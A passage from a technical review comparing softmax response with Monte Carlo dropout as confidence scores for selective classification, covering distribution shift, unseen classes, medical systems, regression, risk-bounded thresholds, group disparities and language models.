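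| Transformer, CIFAR-100 corruptions | 77.0 | 72.6 | 87.3 | 86.8 |
| Transformer, CIFAR-100 subclasses | 79.9 | 76.7 | 81.8 | 83.2 |
| Convolutional, CIFAR-10 corruptions | 72.8 | 75.0 | 86.5 | 86.6 |

On the slides from the new hospital, the dropout system was less accurate and ranked its predictions less well than softmax response, but accuracy mattered more. The AUGRC formula given earlier yields about 0.043 for softmax response and 0.163 for dropout. If the dropout system had kept its low accuracy but ranked its predictions as well as softmax response did, its AUGRC would have been about 0.129. Lower accuracy therefore accounts for roughly 70% of the difference.

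On the corrupted CIFAR-10 images, the convolutional network's two AUROC values were almost equal. Nearly all of dropout's advantage in AURC came from the 2.2-point gain in accuracy. Someone looking only at the AURC figures, 93.0 and 81.4, could wrongly conclude that dropout was much better at ranking errors.

Training also differed between the systems. Jaeger and colleagues used validation data to choose whether to train each softmax network with dropout, and they chose the transformer's learning rate separately for each method. On CAMELYON, they trained the transformer for softmax response without dropout and at a third of the learning rate used for the dropout transformer. The results from the new hospital therefore compare two separately trained networks and do not show how dropout passes would affect the predictions of a fixed network.

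The transformer results on CIFAR-100 are a fairer comparison because both methods used the same training settings. Dropout reduced accuracy by 0.7 points on ordinary test images, 4.4 points on corrupted images and 3.2 points on unseen subclasses. With dropout, the AUROC was slightly lower on corrupted images and slightly higher on unseen subclasses. This suggests that, under shift, the noise harmed the transformer's predictions more than its ranking of them by confidence.

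Monte Carlo dropout instead improved the convolutional network's accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-10 images. Jaeger and colleagues trained the network with dropout for both methods, so averaging the passes probably caused most of the gain. Whether averaging helps under shift may therefore depend on the network and the dataset.

### Text classifiers outside their training data

Varshney, Mishra and Baral (2022), in *Investigating Selective Prediction Approaches Across Several Tasks*, compared abstention methods on 17 text datasets. They trained BERT on three tasks: deciding whether one sentence follows from another, detecting duplicate sentences or questions, and answering questions about a passage. They tested each system on data from the same source as its training data, data from other sources, and adversarial examples written to exploit common weaknesses.

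The table gives the area under the risk-coverage curve in percent, with 30 passes for dropout. The results for other sources and adversarial examples are averages over datasets.

| Training data and task | Same source, softmax | Same source, dropout | Other sources, softmax | Other sources, dropout | Adversarial, softmax | Adversarial, dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QQP, duplicates | 2.00 | 1.80 | 31.72 | 23.61 | 60.90 | 62.52 |
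| MRPC, duplicates | 6.13 | 5.35 | 40.46 | 38.21 | 63.88 | 65.62 |
| SQuAD, questions | 6.71 | 6.00 | 46.73 | 44.35 | 33.69 | 33.05 |
| SNLI, inference | 2.78 | 2.47 | 23.34 | 23.81 | 32.40 | 32.47 |
| MNLI, inference | 5.47 | 4.92 | 16.48 | 16.18 | 28.39 | 29.18 |
| DNLI, inference | 7.36 | 6.69 | 53.59 | 53.67 | 51.85 | 53.24 |

Dropout was better in all six same-source comparisons, but never by more than 0.8 points. Varshney and colleagues describe the gains on other sources as negligible, with one exception. For the system trained on QQP, a collection of Quora questions, dropout reduced the area by 8.1 points, about a quarter. This reduction is too large to ignore when deciding whether dropout can help under shift.

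On adversarial examples, dropout was worse than softmax response for every system except the one trained on SQuAD. Varshney and colleagues attribute this to averaging passes that are individually inaccurate on these examples. On the adversarial duplicate pairs, which share most of their words but may differ in meaning, both scores gave areas above 60, worse than the 50 expected from guessing "duplicate" or "not duplicate" at random. Neither score makes the system safe to use on these pairs, so the difference between the two matters little there.

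The averages may also hide changes in accuracy. Varshney and colleagues combined the predictions from the dropout passes, which can change the answers, and they report only the combined area, so the gain on QQP could come from better answers, better ranking or both.

### Classes absent from the training data

A classifier is always wrong about an image whose class was absent from its training data, because it cannot output the right label. A selective classifier should therefore give such images low confidence.

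Jaeger and colleagues found that neither score was consistently better on this task. For the CIFAR-100 transformer, the AUROC for separating correctly classified images from photographs of house numbers was 93.8% with softmax response and 89.0% with the MC-mean response. When unfamiliar classes from TinyImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, replaced the house numbers, the AUROC was 89.7% with softmax response and 92.7% with the MC-mean response.

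For the convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, mutual information separated house numbers from familiar images with an AUROC of 90.4%, compared with 96.2% for expected entropy and 95.8% for softmax response. Mutual information should be especially useful for this task if it measures what a model has not learned.

Dropout did better in a larger study of ImageNet models. In *A Framework for Benchmarking Class-Out-of-Distribution Detection and Its Application to ImageNet*, Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023) built tests with 11 levels of difficulty for 525 trained classifiers. They took the unseen classes from a larger version of ImageNet, leaving out any that overlapped with the 1,000 training classes.

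The difficulty levels were based on each classifier's average confidence on 150 images of each unseen class. The easiest level contained the 1,000 classes with the lowest average confidence, and the hardest contained those with the highest. The classifier was then tested on 50 other images from each class. One of the hardest classes was the viceroy butterfly, which looks very much like the monarch butterfly in the training data. Every model classified more than half of the viceroy images as monarchs.

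The dropout score was the entropy of the average output over 30 passes. It generally separated familiar from unseen classes better than softmax response, especially at the easier levels. The gain tended to be larger at the easier levels for MobileNets, which are small networks designed for phones, but was larger at the harder levels for vision transformers.

Galil and colleagues also compared the dropout score with the entropy of a single ordinary pass and found that dropout was only slightly better at most levels. Much of the improvement over softmax response therefore came from using entropy, which requires no extra passes.

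Entropy can distinguish images that softmax response ranks equally. If an image has a top probability of .5, its entropy is 0.69 when one other class has the remaining .5, and 4.15 when the remainder is spread evenly over 999 classes. An unfamiliar image may weakly resemble many training classes. It would then have higher entropy, and so lower confidence, than a familiar image that could belong to either of two classes.

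The small remaining gain from dropout is also hard to interpret, because the scores were not tested on exactly the same unseen classes. Galil and colleagues built a separate test for each combination of model and score, so that no score would be tested on classes chosen to be difficult for another. This avoids favouring the alternatives to softmax response, but a comparison on one fixed set of classes would show more clearly what the 30 passes added.

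### Two medical systems from 2026

Dropout fails most clearly in *SECURE-AI*, the study of cough detection. The researchers ran a trained classifier on 12,161 recordings collected from the public, which included coughs, speech and breathing. They ranked its predictions by the entropy of the mean output over 20 dropout passes. On average, the classifier was more confident when it was wrong, with an entropy of 0.451 for wrong predictions and 0.571 for correct ones.

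Rejecting the less confident half of the recordings reduced accuracy from 78.2% to 60.4%, and from 97.2% to 95.3% on a cleaner set of environmental sounds. In both cases, rejecting recordings at random would have given higher accuracy.

Many of the errors were sounds that every dropout pass wrongly classified as coughs. The researchers listened to 186 of these and found that 61% were speech, mostly people saying letters or counting. Mutual information was close to zero for both correct and wrong predictions. A different score, based on the distance between a recording's internal features and those of correctly detected coughs, separated true coughs from false ones with an AUROC of 0.86.

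The decision rule may have contributed to the reversed ranking. The classifier reported a cough only when the probability of a cough was at least .7, so the entropy of a reported cough could not exceed about 0.61. A recording with a cough probability of .5 was classified as "not a cough" and had the maximum entropy of 0.69, even if the answer was right. More than 80% of the errors were false coughs, so errors would tend to have lower entropy than many correct answers. Using the probability of the reported answer as the confidence score would avoid this mismatch.

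Would softmax response have done better? The researchers judged the ordinary softmax confidence unusable for rejection, but they did not report its accuracy at 50% coverage. The other results point in different directions:

- The averaged dropout output was close to the ordinary output. With two classes, the entropy of the mean ranks inputs in the same order as the MC-mean response, so softmax response should have done about as badly as dropout.
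- After temperature scaling and a change of decision threshold, the softmax output gave accuracy more than 11 points above the baseline at 50% coverage, or about 89%. Temperature scaling cannot change the ranking of two-class predictions, so softmax response must already have ranked them fairly well.

The change of threshold does not resolve the conflict. A threshold of .54 after scaling corresponds to an original cough probability of about .80, so the new system needed a higher probability to report a cough, which removed about 920 false coughs. Even if all of them were in the more confident half of the recordings, removing them would have added only about 15 points of accuracy. Softmax response with the original threshold would therefore have been at least 74% accurate at 50% coverage, well above the 60.4% for dropout.

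That calculation assumes that the researchers ranked predictions by the larger of the two probabilities. It suggests that softmax response was better than dropout, but not that softmax response was useful, because accuracy was already 78.2% with no rejections. A risk-coverage curve for the ordinary output with the original threshold would settle the question.

Dropout gave the opposite result in Sharma's brain-scan study, where deferring the 5% of scans with the highest entropy removed roughly half of the errors. However, there is no softmax ranking of the same scans for comparison. The cough and brain-scan studies also differ in their data, networks and decision rules, so we cannot tell from them when dropout will succeed on medical data.

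### Regression has no softmax response

A regression network predicts a number, such as a temperature or the length of a patient's hospital stay. It has no class probabilities, so softmax response is undefined for it. Geifman and El-Yaniv left regression to future work.

MC dropout still provides a score. Suppose a network predicts a hospital stay of 41 hours for two patients, and five dropout passes give these results:

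| Patient | Predictions from five passes (hours) | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40, 42, 41, 43, 39 | 41 | 2 |
| B | 30, 50, 41, 52, 32 | 41 | 80.8 |

The ordinary pass predicts 41 for both patients, so it cannot rank one prediction above the other. With dropout, the system would reject patient B first because that prediction has the higher variance. Since the predictions are numbers, the risk would be an average error, such as the mean squared difference between the predicted and actual stay, instead of the share of wrong labels.

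This ranking can still fail when the outcomes themselves are unpredictable. Two kinds of patient might both stay for 41 hours on average, while stays vary by two hours for one and by twenty for the other. If the network has learned both averages well, the dropout passes may agree closely for every patient, so the variance would not identify the patients with large errors. In classification, softmax response can capture some of this unpredictability because an ambiguous input tends to have a lower top probability. A regression network needs an extra output to do the same, such as an estimate of the outcome's variance.

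Dropout's weaknesses matter more in regression than in classification, because an ordinary regression network has no softmax response to use instead. In curve-fitting experiments by Djupskås and colleagues, the spread between dropout passes stayed almost constant where training data were missing.

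## What the match means for safety baselines

In work on safe classifiers, "baseline" can mean either the simple method that a new research method must beat or the minimum protection in a running system, such as a rule that sends low-confidence cases to a person. Because softmax response closely matches Monte Carlo dropout on standard benchmarks and takes less compute, it is a good choice for research comparisons. But the match is not evidence that either score is an adequate safeguard.

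### A baseline for comparing methods

A score that needs extra passes, training or labels should beat softmax response on the same predictions. If the predictions differ, the gain may come from better classification, as Feng and colleagues found for methods that learn when to abstain. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) reports the same pattern in language models. Models trained to abstain seem to do better mainly because their answers improve, while their decisions about when to abstain improve little.

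*Selective Prior Synchronization via SYNC Loss* includes a test of this kind. SYNC trains SelectiveNet's learned abstention score to agree with softmax response. The table gives each network's selective risk, in percent, on a 100-class subset of ImageNet, first with predictions ranked by the learned score and then by softmax response.

| Coverage | SelectiveNet, learned | SelectiveNet, softmax | SYNC, learned | SYNC, softmax |
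|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 21.07 | 21.07 | 20.19 | 20.19 |
| 90% | 16.27 | 15.69 | 14.79 | 15.17 |
| 70% | 8.27 | 8.45 | 7.33 | 8.95 |
| 50% | 5.51 | 4.51 | 3.25 | 5.60 |
| 30% | 4.62 | 2.13 | 1.69 | 3.24 |
| 10% | 4.00 | 0.20 | 0.93 | 0.80 |

SelectiveNet's learned score mostly fails the test, while SYNC's passes at every coverage shown except 10%. On CIFAR-100, however, SYNC's score had a risk of 8.90% at 60% coverage, compared with 5.95% for softmax response on the same network.

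Part of SYNC's advantage on ImageNet also comes from a weaker baseline. At 50% coverage and below, softmax response works worse on the SYNC network than on SelectiveNet, even though the SYNC network is more accurate. The new training method seems to have made the softmax ranking worse. A fair comparison should therefore include softmax response on an ordinary network, but the tables give that network's error rate only at full coverage. The tables also omit MC dropout, although the paper describes it as a standard method.

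*CHASE* (Jhawar, Geng and colleagues, 2026) reports both baselines on the task of deciding from simulated motion data whether two cell-sized lipid bubbles are connected. The results are averages over ten simulated datasets with 672 test sequences each. The last column is calculated from the other two and is approximate.

| Method | Accuracy at full coverage | Risk at 80% coverage | Share of its own errors rejected |
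|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax response | 90.06% | 4.40% | 65% |
| MC dropout | 89.43% | 4.50% | 66% |
| ConfidNet (learned confidence score) | 90.06% | 4.51% | 64% |
| Ensemble of separately trained networks | 90.52% | 3.82% | 68% |
| CHASE-Fusion | 91.01% | 4.25% | 62% |

The risks of softmax response and dropout differ by 0.10 points, or about half an error among 538 answers. Their accuracies also differ, so they did not score the same predictions. ConfidNet has exactly the same accuracy as softmax response, which suggests that those two methods scored the same predictions, and ConfidNet does slightly worse.

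CHASE-Fusion has a lower risk than softmax response but rejects a smaller share of its errors, so its lower risk seems to come from higher accuracy. But Jhawar and colleagues mainly want the system to abstain when the evidence is too weak to support any answer. About 48% of CHASE-Fusion's abstentions were on sequences with such weak evidence, compared with 34% for softmax response.

When two networks differ in accuracy, researchers sometimes stop training the more accurate one early so that the two match. Differentially private training adds noise to limit what a model can reveal about any one training example. In *Training Private Models That Know What They Don't Know*, Rabanser, Thudi and colleagues (2023) point out that early stopping fails as a way to match these models because it also changes the level of privacy. They instead measure how far each network's curve is from the best possible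 curve at its accuracy.

### Why agreement is not a second opinion

Suppose a system answers only when both scores are above their thresholds. This helps if the scores accept different errors. In Geifman and El-Yaniv's CIFAR-10 test, the network made about 679 errors. At 90% coverage, 260 of them remained under softmax response and 263 under dropout. If the two scores missed errors independently, only about 101 would pass both checks:

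$$679 \times \frac{260}{679} \times \frac{263}{679} \approx 101.$$

If softmax response and Monte Carlo dropout missed the same errors, about 260 errors would pass both checks, and the second check would catch almost nothing that the first had missed. The published risks are consistent with the two scores missing either the same errors or different ones.

The true number is probably much closer to 260. Both scores come from the same weights, training data and input. If the network has learned to recognise cows by the grass behind them, every dropout pass uses weights with that flaw. A wrong prediction with a large logit margin has a high softmax response, and moderate noise rarely changes the predicted class. In the cough study, every dropout pass mistook many recordings of speech for coughs.

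Tran and colleagues show similar failures in systems that answer questions about musical performances from video and sound. In one example, most frames show a single performer while several instruments play. Softmax response and MC dropout gave high confidence to the same wrong answer. So did two other scores computed from the network's output, one that rescales the logits separately for each class and one that sums the squared probabilities. Tran and colleagues chose these examples to show where their method helps, so we can't infer from them how common such errors are.

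Private training can create confident errors too. Rabanser and colleagues trained simple classifiers on 1,000 points from one class and a single distant point from another. All the private models misclassified that point, and those with stronger privacy were more confident in the wrong class. Accuracy alone would not show this difference in confidence.

A separately trained model would be a more independent check, but training it takes more computation and, if the training is private, uses up part of the privacy allowance. Rabanser and colleagues estimate that each model in an ensemble of five could use only about 45% of a single model's allowance. Softmax response and MC dropout use up no more of the allowance because neither uses the training data again.

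### A threshold with a guaranteed error rate

In the procedure behind Geifman and El-Yaniv's guaranteed error rates on CIFAR, the user sets a target risk and a failure probability $\delta$, and supplies $m$ labelled inputs that the network was not trained on.

1. Sort the inputs by confidence score.
2. Use the score in the middle of the list as a trial threshold. Count the accepted inputs, $n$, and the errors among them, $e$.
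3. Calculate an upper bound $b$ on the true selective risk.
4. If $b$ is below the target, try a lower threshold, which accepts more inputs. Otherwise, try a higher one.
5. Continue in this way, halving the range each time, for $k = \lceil \log_2 m \rceil$ trials.

The bound is the value of $b$ that solves

$$\sum_{j=0}^{e} \binom{n}{j} b^j (1-b)^{n-j} = \frac{\delta}{k}.$$

The left side is the chance of seeing $e$ errors or fewer in $n$ answers if the true error rate were $b$. The procedure divides $\delta$ by $k$ because each trial threshold is another chance for a misleadingly low error count. With 5,000 labelled images there are 13 trials, so if $\delta$ is 0.001, each trial can have a failure probability of about 1 in 13,000. At that level, a bound of 1% requires at least 943 accepted images, even with no errors.

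On CIFAR-10, with a target error rate of 1% and a $\delta$ of 0.001, the chosen threshold accepted 78.2% of the labelled images with an error rate of 0.79%. On 5,000 other images, the system answered 78.6% with an error rate of 0.92%. Geifman and El-Yaniv report a bound of 0.99% on the error rate.

That bound appears to be too low. The figures imply 31 errors among 3,911 accepted images, for which the formula gives a bound of about 1.5%. A bound of 0.99% would correspond to a failure probability of roughly 12% for that one trial. For the 2% target, the formula gives a bound of about 2.5%. The error rates on the test images were still below the targets, but a single test set cannot distinguish a 99.9% guarantee from a much weaker one. Anyone who relies on the procedure should recalculate the bound.

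The correction for repeated trials is also slightly too lenient. It covers only the 13 thresholds that the search tries, but which 13 it tries depends on the labels. Correcting for all 5,000 possible thresholds would raise the bound from about 1.5% to about 1.8%.

Because the procedure uses only the ranking, a poor score does not invalidate the bound, but it can force the system to abstain much more often or leave the bound far above the target. With MC dropout, the operator must use the same dropout rate and number of passes when choosing the threshold and when applying it. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) takes a similar approach to answers from language models, accepting any uncertainty score and using labelled examples to find the most permissive threshold whose error bound meets the target.

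The guarantee assumes that future inputs come from the same source as the labelled ones. If a hospital buys a new scanner, the guarantee for the old scanner does not apply to the new one, whichever score the hospital uses.

### When thresholds miss their targets

A threshold set on training data can miss its coverage target by a wide margin, even when the test data come from the same source. In the SelectiveNet paper, softmax response's coverage of CIFAR-10 test images was on average 12 percentage points too low across six targets. With a target of 95%, it answered only 82.3%, so an operator who expected people to review 5% of cases would have had to send them nearly 18%.

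A separate set of images solves this problem. The images need no labels if the aim is only to control coverage, which is how often the system answers. For 90% coverage, the operator sets the threshold so that 90% of these images score above it. With 5,000 images, the true coverage is within 2.8 points of the target with 99.9% probability, according to Geifman and El-Yaniv's formula. Getting within one point would take about 38,000 images. This method does not control how often the system is wrong.

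Tran and colleagues set thresholds on one part of their test data and applied them to the rest. The resulting error rates were close to the targets, as expected when both parts come from the same source.

Jhawar and colleagues ran a harder test, training on sequences with one kind of ambiguity and testing on another, with thresholds set for 80% coverage. The ensemble answered about 72% of the sequences in one direction and 73% in the other, with error rates of 12.6% and 15.0%, compared with 3.8% on familiar data. It abstained more often than planned and still made several times as many errors per answer, so an operator cannot treat a rise in abstentions as a sign that the safeguard is working. Coverage with one of the researchers' own scores was 59% in one direction and 88% in the other. The published comparison does not cover softmax response or MC dropout, but thresholds for those scores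 could miss their target coverage in the same way.

### Groups with more errors

A low average error rate can hide a high error rate in a small group of answers. If 98% of a system's answers have an error rate of 0.5% and the other 2% have an error rate of 25%, the average is still just under 1%.

Abstention can make such differences worse. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, tested it on five datasets in which networks tend to rely on misleading clues. One task was to find fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays. Doctors often treat the fluid with a chest tube, so a network can learn to look for the tube. It then tends to miss patients who have the fluid but no tube, some of whom may not yet have been diagnosed or treated.

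Average accuracy improved with abstention on all five datasets, but the results for the least accurate group varied:

- On MultiNLI, where the network judges whether one sentence follows from another, reducing coverage to 50% raised this group's accuracy from 65% to 75%. The next-worst group went from 77% to 95%, so the gap grew from 12 to 20 points.
- On the X-rays, bird photographs and online comments, the group's accuracy sometimes rose and sometimes fell.
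- On CelebA, where the network identifies hair colour, the group's accuracy fell as the system abstained more.

Jones and colleagues explain this with a signed confidence score, which is positive for a right prediction and negative for a wrong one. Abstention removes the predictions closest to zero, so if a group has many confident errors, those errors remain.

For example, suppose the signed confidence in each of three groups follows a normal curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the system abstains whenever the confidence is below 1.

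| Group | Mean signed confidence | Accuracy without abstention | Share answered | Accuracy of the answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.74 | 77% | 44% | 91% |
| B | 0.39 | 65% | 35% | 77% |
| C | −0.25 | 40% | 33% | 32% |

A and B both improve, but the gap between them widens slightly. Group C becomes less accurate, as any group that starts below 50% does under these assumptions.

Jones and colleagues also compared softmax response with a hypothetical system that gave the same numbers of right and wrong answers but spread them across groups without favouring any. Softmax response was substantially worse for the least accurate group. They found similar results with MC dropout, so switching between the two scores is unlikely to fix this.

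A different training method helped much more. It made the groups' accuracies similar before any abstention, and abstention then improved accuracy in every group. The method requires group labels during training, which are not always available. An operator who has group labels for the test data can at least plot a separate risk-coverage curve for each group.

Rabanser shows that a model's owner can also create unequal treatment on purpose, by manipulating the model's confidence to refuse service to chosen people while keeping its accuracy high. The proposed defence checks the model's calibration and uses cryptographic proofs to verify its outputs. Ranking does not require calibration, but calibration can help reveal this manipulation. If a model assigns 60% confidence to its predictions for a group but is right 95% of the time, the low confidence may be artificial.

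### Language and multimodal models

A large language model uses a softmax to choose each token, which is a word or part of a word. If the answer must come from a fixed list, such as the letters A to D, softmax response works much as it does for an image classifier.

Few comparisons from 2025 and 2026 include both scores, and direct tests on large generative language models are hard to find. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) cites Xin and colleagues' 2021 comparison of confidence estimators for language tasks. That comparison and the text studies by Kamath, Varshney and Holm predate the current generation of models.

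Tran and colleagues' 2026 study of audio-visual question answering, in which systems choose from a fixed list of answers, is one of the closest recent tests. The table compares softmax response with the MC-mean response on three systems, with AURC in percent.

| System | AURC, softmax | AURC, dropout | Coverage at 1% risk, softmax | Coverage at 1% risk, dropout | Coverage at 1% risk, perfect ranking |
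|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QA-TIGER | 8.67 | 8.69 | 14.3% | 16.8% | 78.1% |
| ST-AVQA | 16.05 | 16.07 | 1.7% | 1.7% | 71.7% |
| TSPM | 10.40 | 10.40 | 8.8% | 8.7% | 76.9% |

In eight further comparisons, which used rarer questions or a different mix of questions, the AURC values never differed by more than 0.07 points. So the match also holds for at least some newer systems that take several kinds of input, including when the questions change in these ways.

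Dropout's lead for QA-TIGER at 1% risk is not very convincing, because a few confident errors can change coverage considerably at such a strict limit. On one of the further tests, softmax response had higher coverage than dropout, at 1.5% compared with 0.2%. These systems can answer very few questions at a 1% error rate with either score, so the match between the scores has little value as a safeguard.

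#### Free-form answers

Free-form answers are harder to score because the probability of a whole answer is the product of its token probabilities, so longer answers tend to score lower. If every token has a probability of .95, a 5-token answer scores .77 and a 20-token answer scores .36. Averaging the log probabilities over the tokens removes this direct effect of length.

A model can also split its probability among different wordings of the same answer. It might give .45 to "Paris" and .40 to "The capital is Paris". The top answer then scores .45, although the model gives Paris at least .85 in total. MC dropout does not solve this problem, because averaging over passes still gives each wording its own probability.

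#### Models trained without dropout

Another problem is that many large language models were trained without dropout. Liu, Bauer and Manning (2025), in *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining*, note that BERT, GPT-2 and T5 were trained with a dropout rate of 0.1, whereas the developers of the LLaMA models do not report using any. Dropout reduces overfitting, and a model that sees each training text only once overfits very little.

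Liu and colleagues pretrained BERT and two sizes of Pythia with and without dropout. The models trained without it predicted text better and scored higher on tests of grammar and question answering, so developers have little reason to bring dropout back for pretraining. Fine-tuning can be different because it often repeats a small dataset several times, and Liu and colleagues left dropout on when fine-tuning.

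An operator who controls the software can still switch on dropout in a model that was trained without it. *Distilling What Matters* (2026) reports the closest test, which forced dropout on at a rate of 0.1 in GPT2-XL and OPT-2.7B. Over three passes on 500 text sequences, the top probability moved by 0.07 to 0.08 on average, and mutual information was above zero for every sequence. Dropout therefore changed the outputs, but the test did not examine whether it changed them more for wrong answers. GPT-2 was trained with dropout at that rate, so its result may not carry over to models trained without it. Those models have not learned to tolerate missing units, so their outputs may vary for reasons unrelated to their chance of being right.

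Caiado and Hahsler (2026), in *Dropout Robustness and Cognitive Profiling of Transformer Models via Stochastic Inference*, found that dropout can make a model's answers less accurate. They fine-tuned 19 small language models, the largest with about 355 million parameters, to judge statements as true or false. With dropout at a rate of 0.1, accuracy fell in 10 of the 19. In the worst case, the accuracy of a version of RoBERTa already specialised for question answering fell from 73.5% to 49.7%, about the level of guessing.

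Caiado and Hahsler's results are weaker than their conclusion that MC dropout is unsuitable for measuring uncertainty in these models. They describe more than half of the 19 models as severely affected, but only five lost more than about four points, and the test set had just 200 statements. They also measured the accuracy of each pass separately, whereas MC dropout normally averages the passes first. In Holm and colleagues' work, averaging ten passes recovered all the performance that a single dropout pass had lost. A system could also keep its ordinary answers and use dropout only to score them, but Caiado and Hahsler did not test how well dropout ranked the errors.

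#### The cost of repeated passes

Repeated passes also take more computation in these models. Dropout in a language model usually acts in every layer, so each pass repeats almost the whole computation. Geifman and El-Yaniv warn that effective MC dropout can need hundreds of passes. Scoring a finished answer 20 times is faster than writing it 20 times, because each scoring pass can process all the tokens together, but the total time still grows with the number of passes. People who use a model through a provider's interface usually cannot switch on dropout at all.

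A direct comparison would be fairly simple for multiple-choice questions. Researchers could keep an open-weight model's answers without dropout fixed and rank them twice, once by their probability without dropout and once by their average probability over dropout passes. For free-form answers, they would also need a reliable way to judge which answers are right, because grading mistakes would affect both risk-coverage curves.
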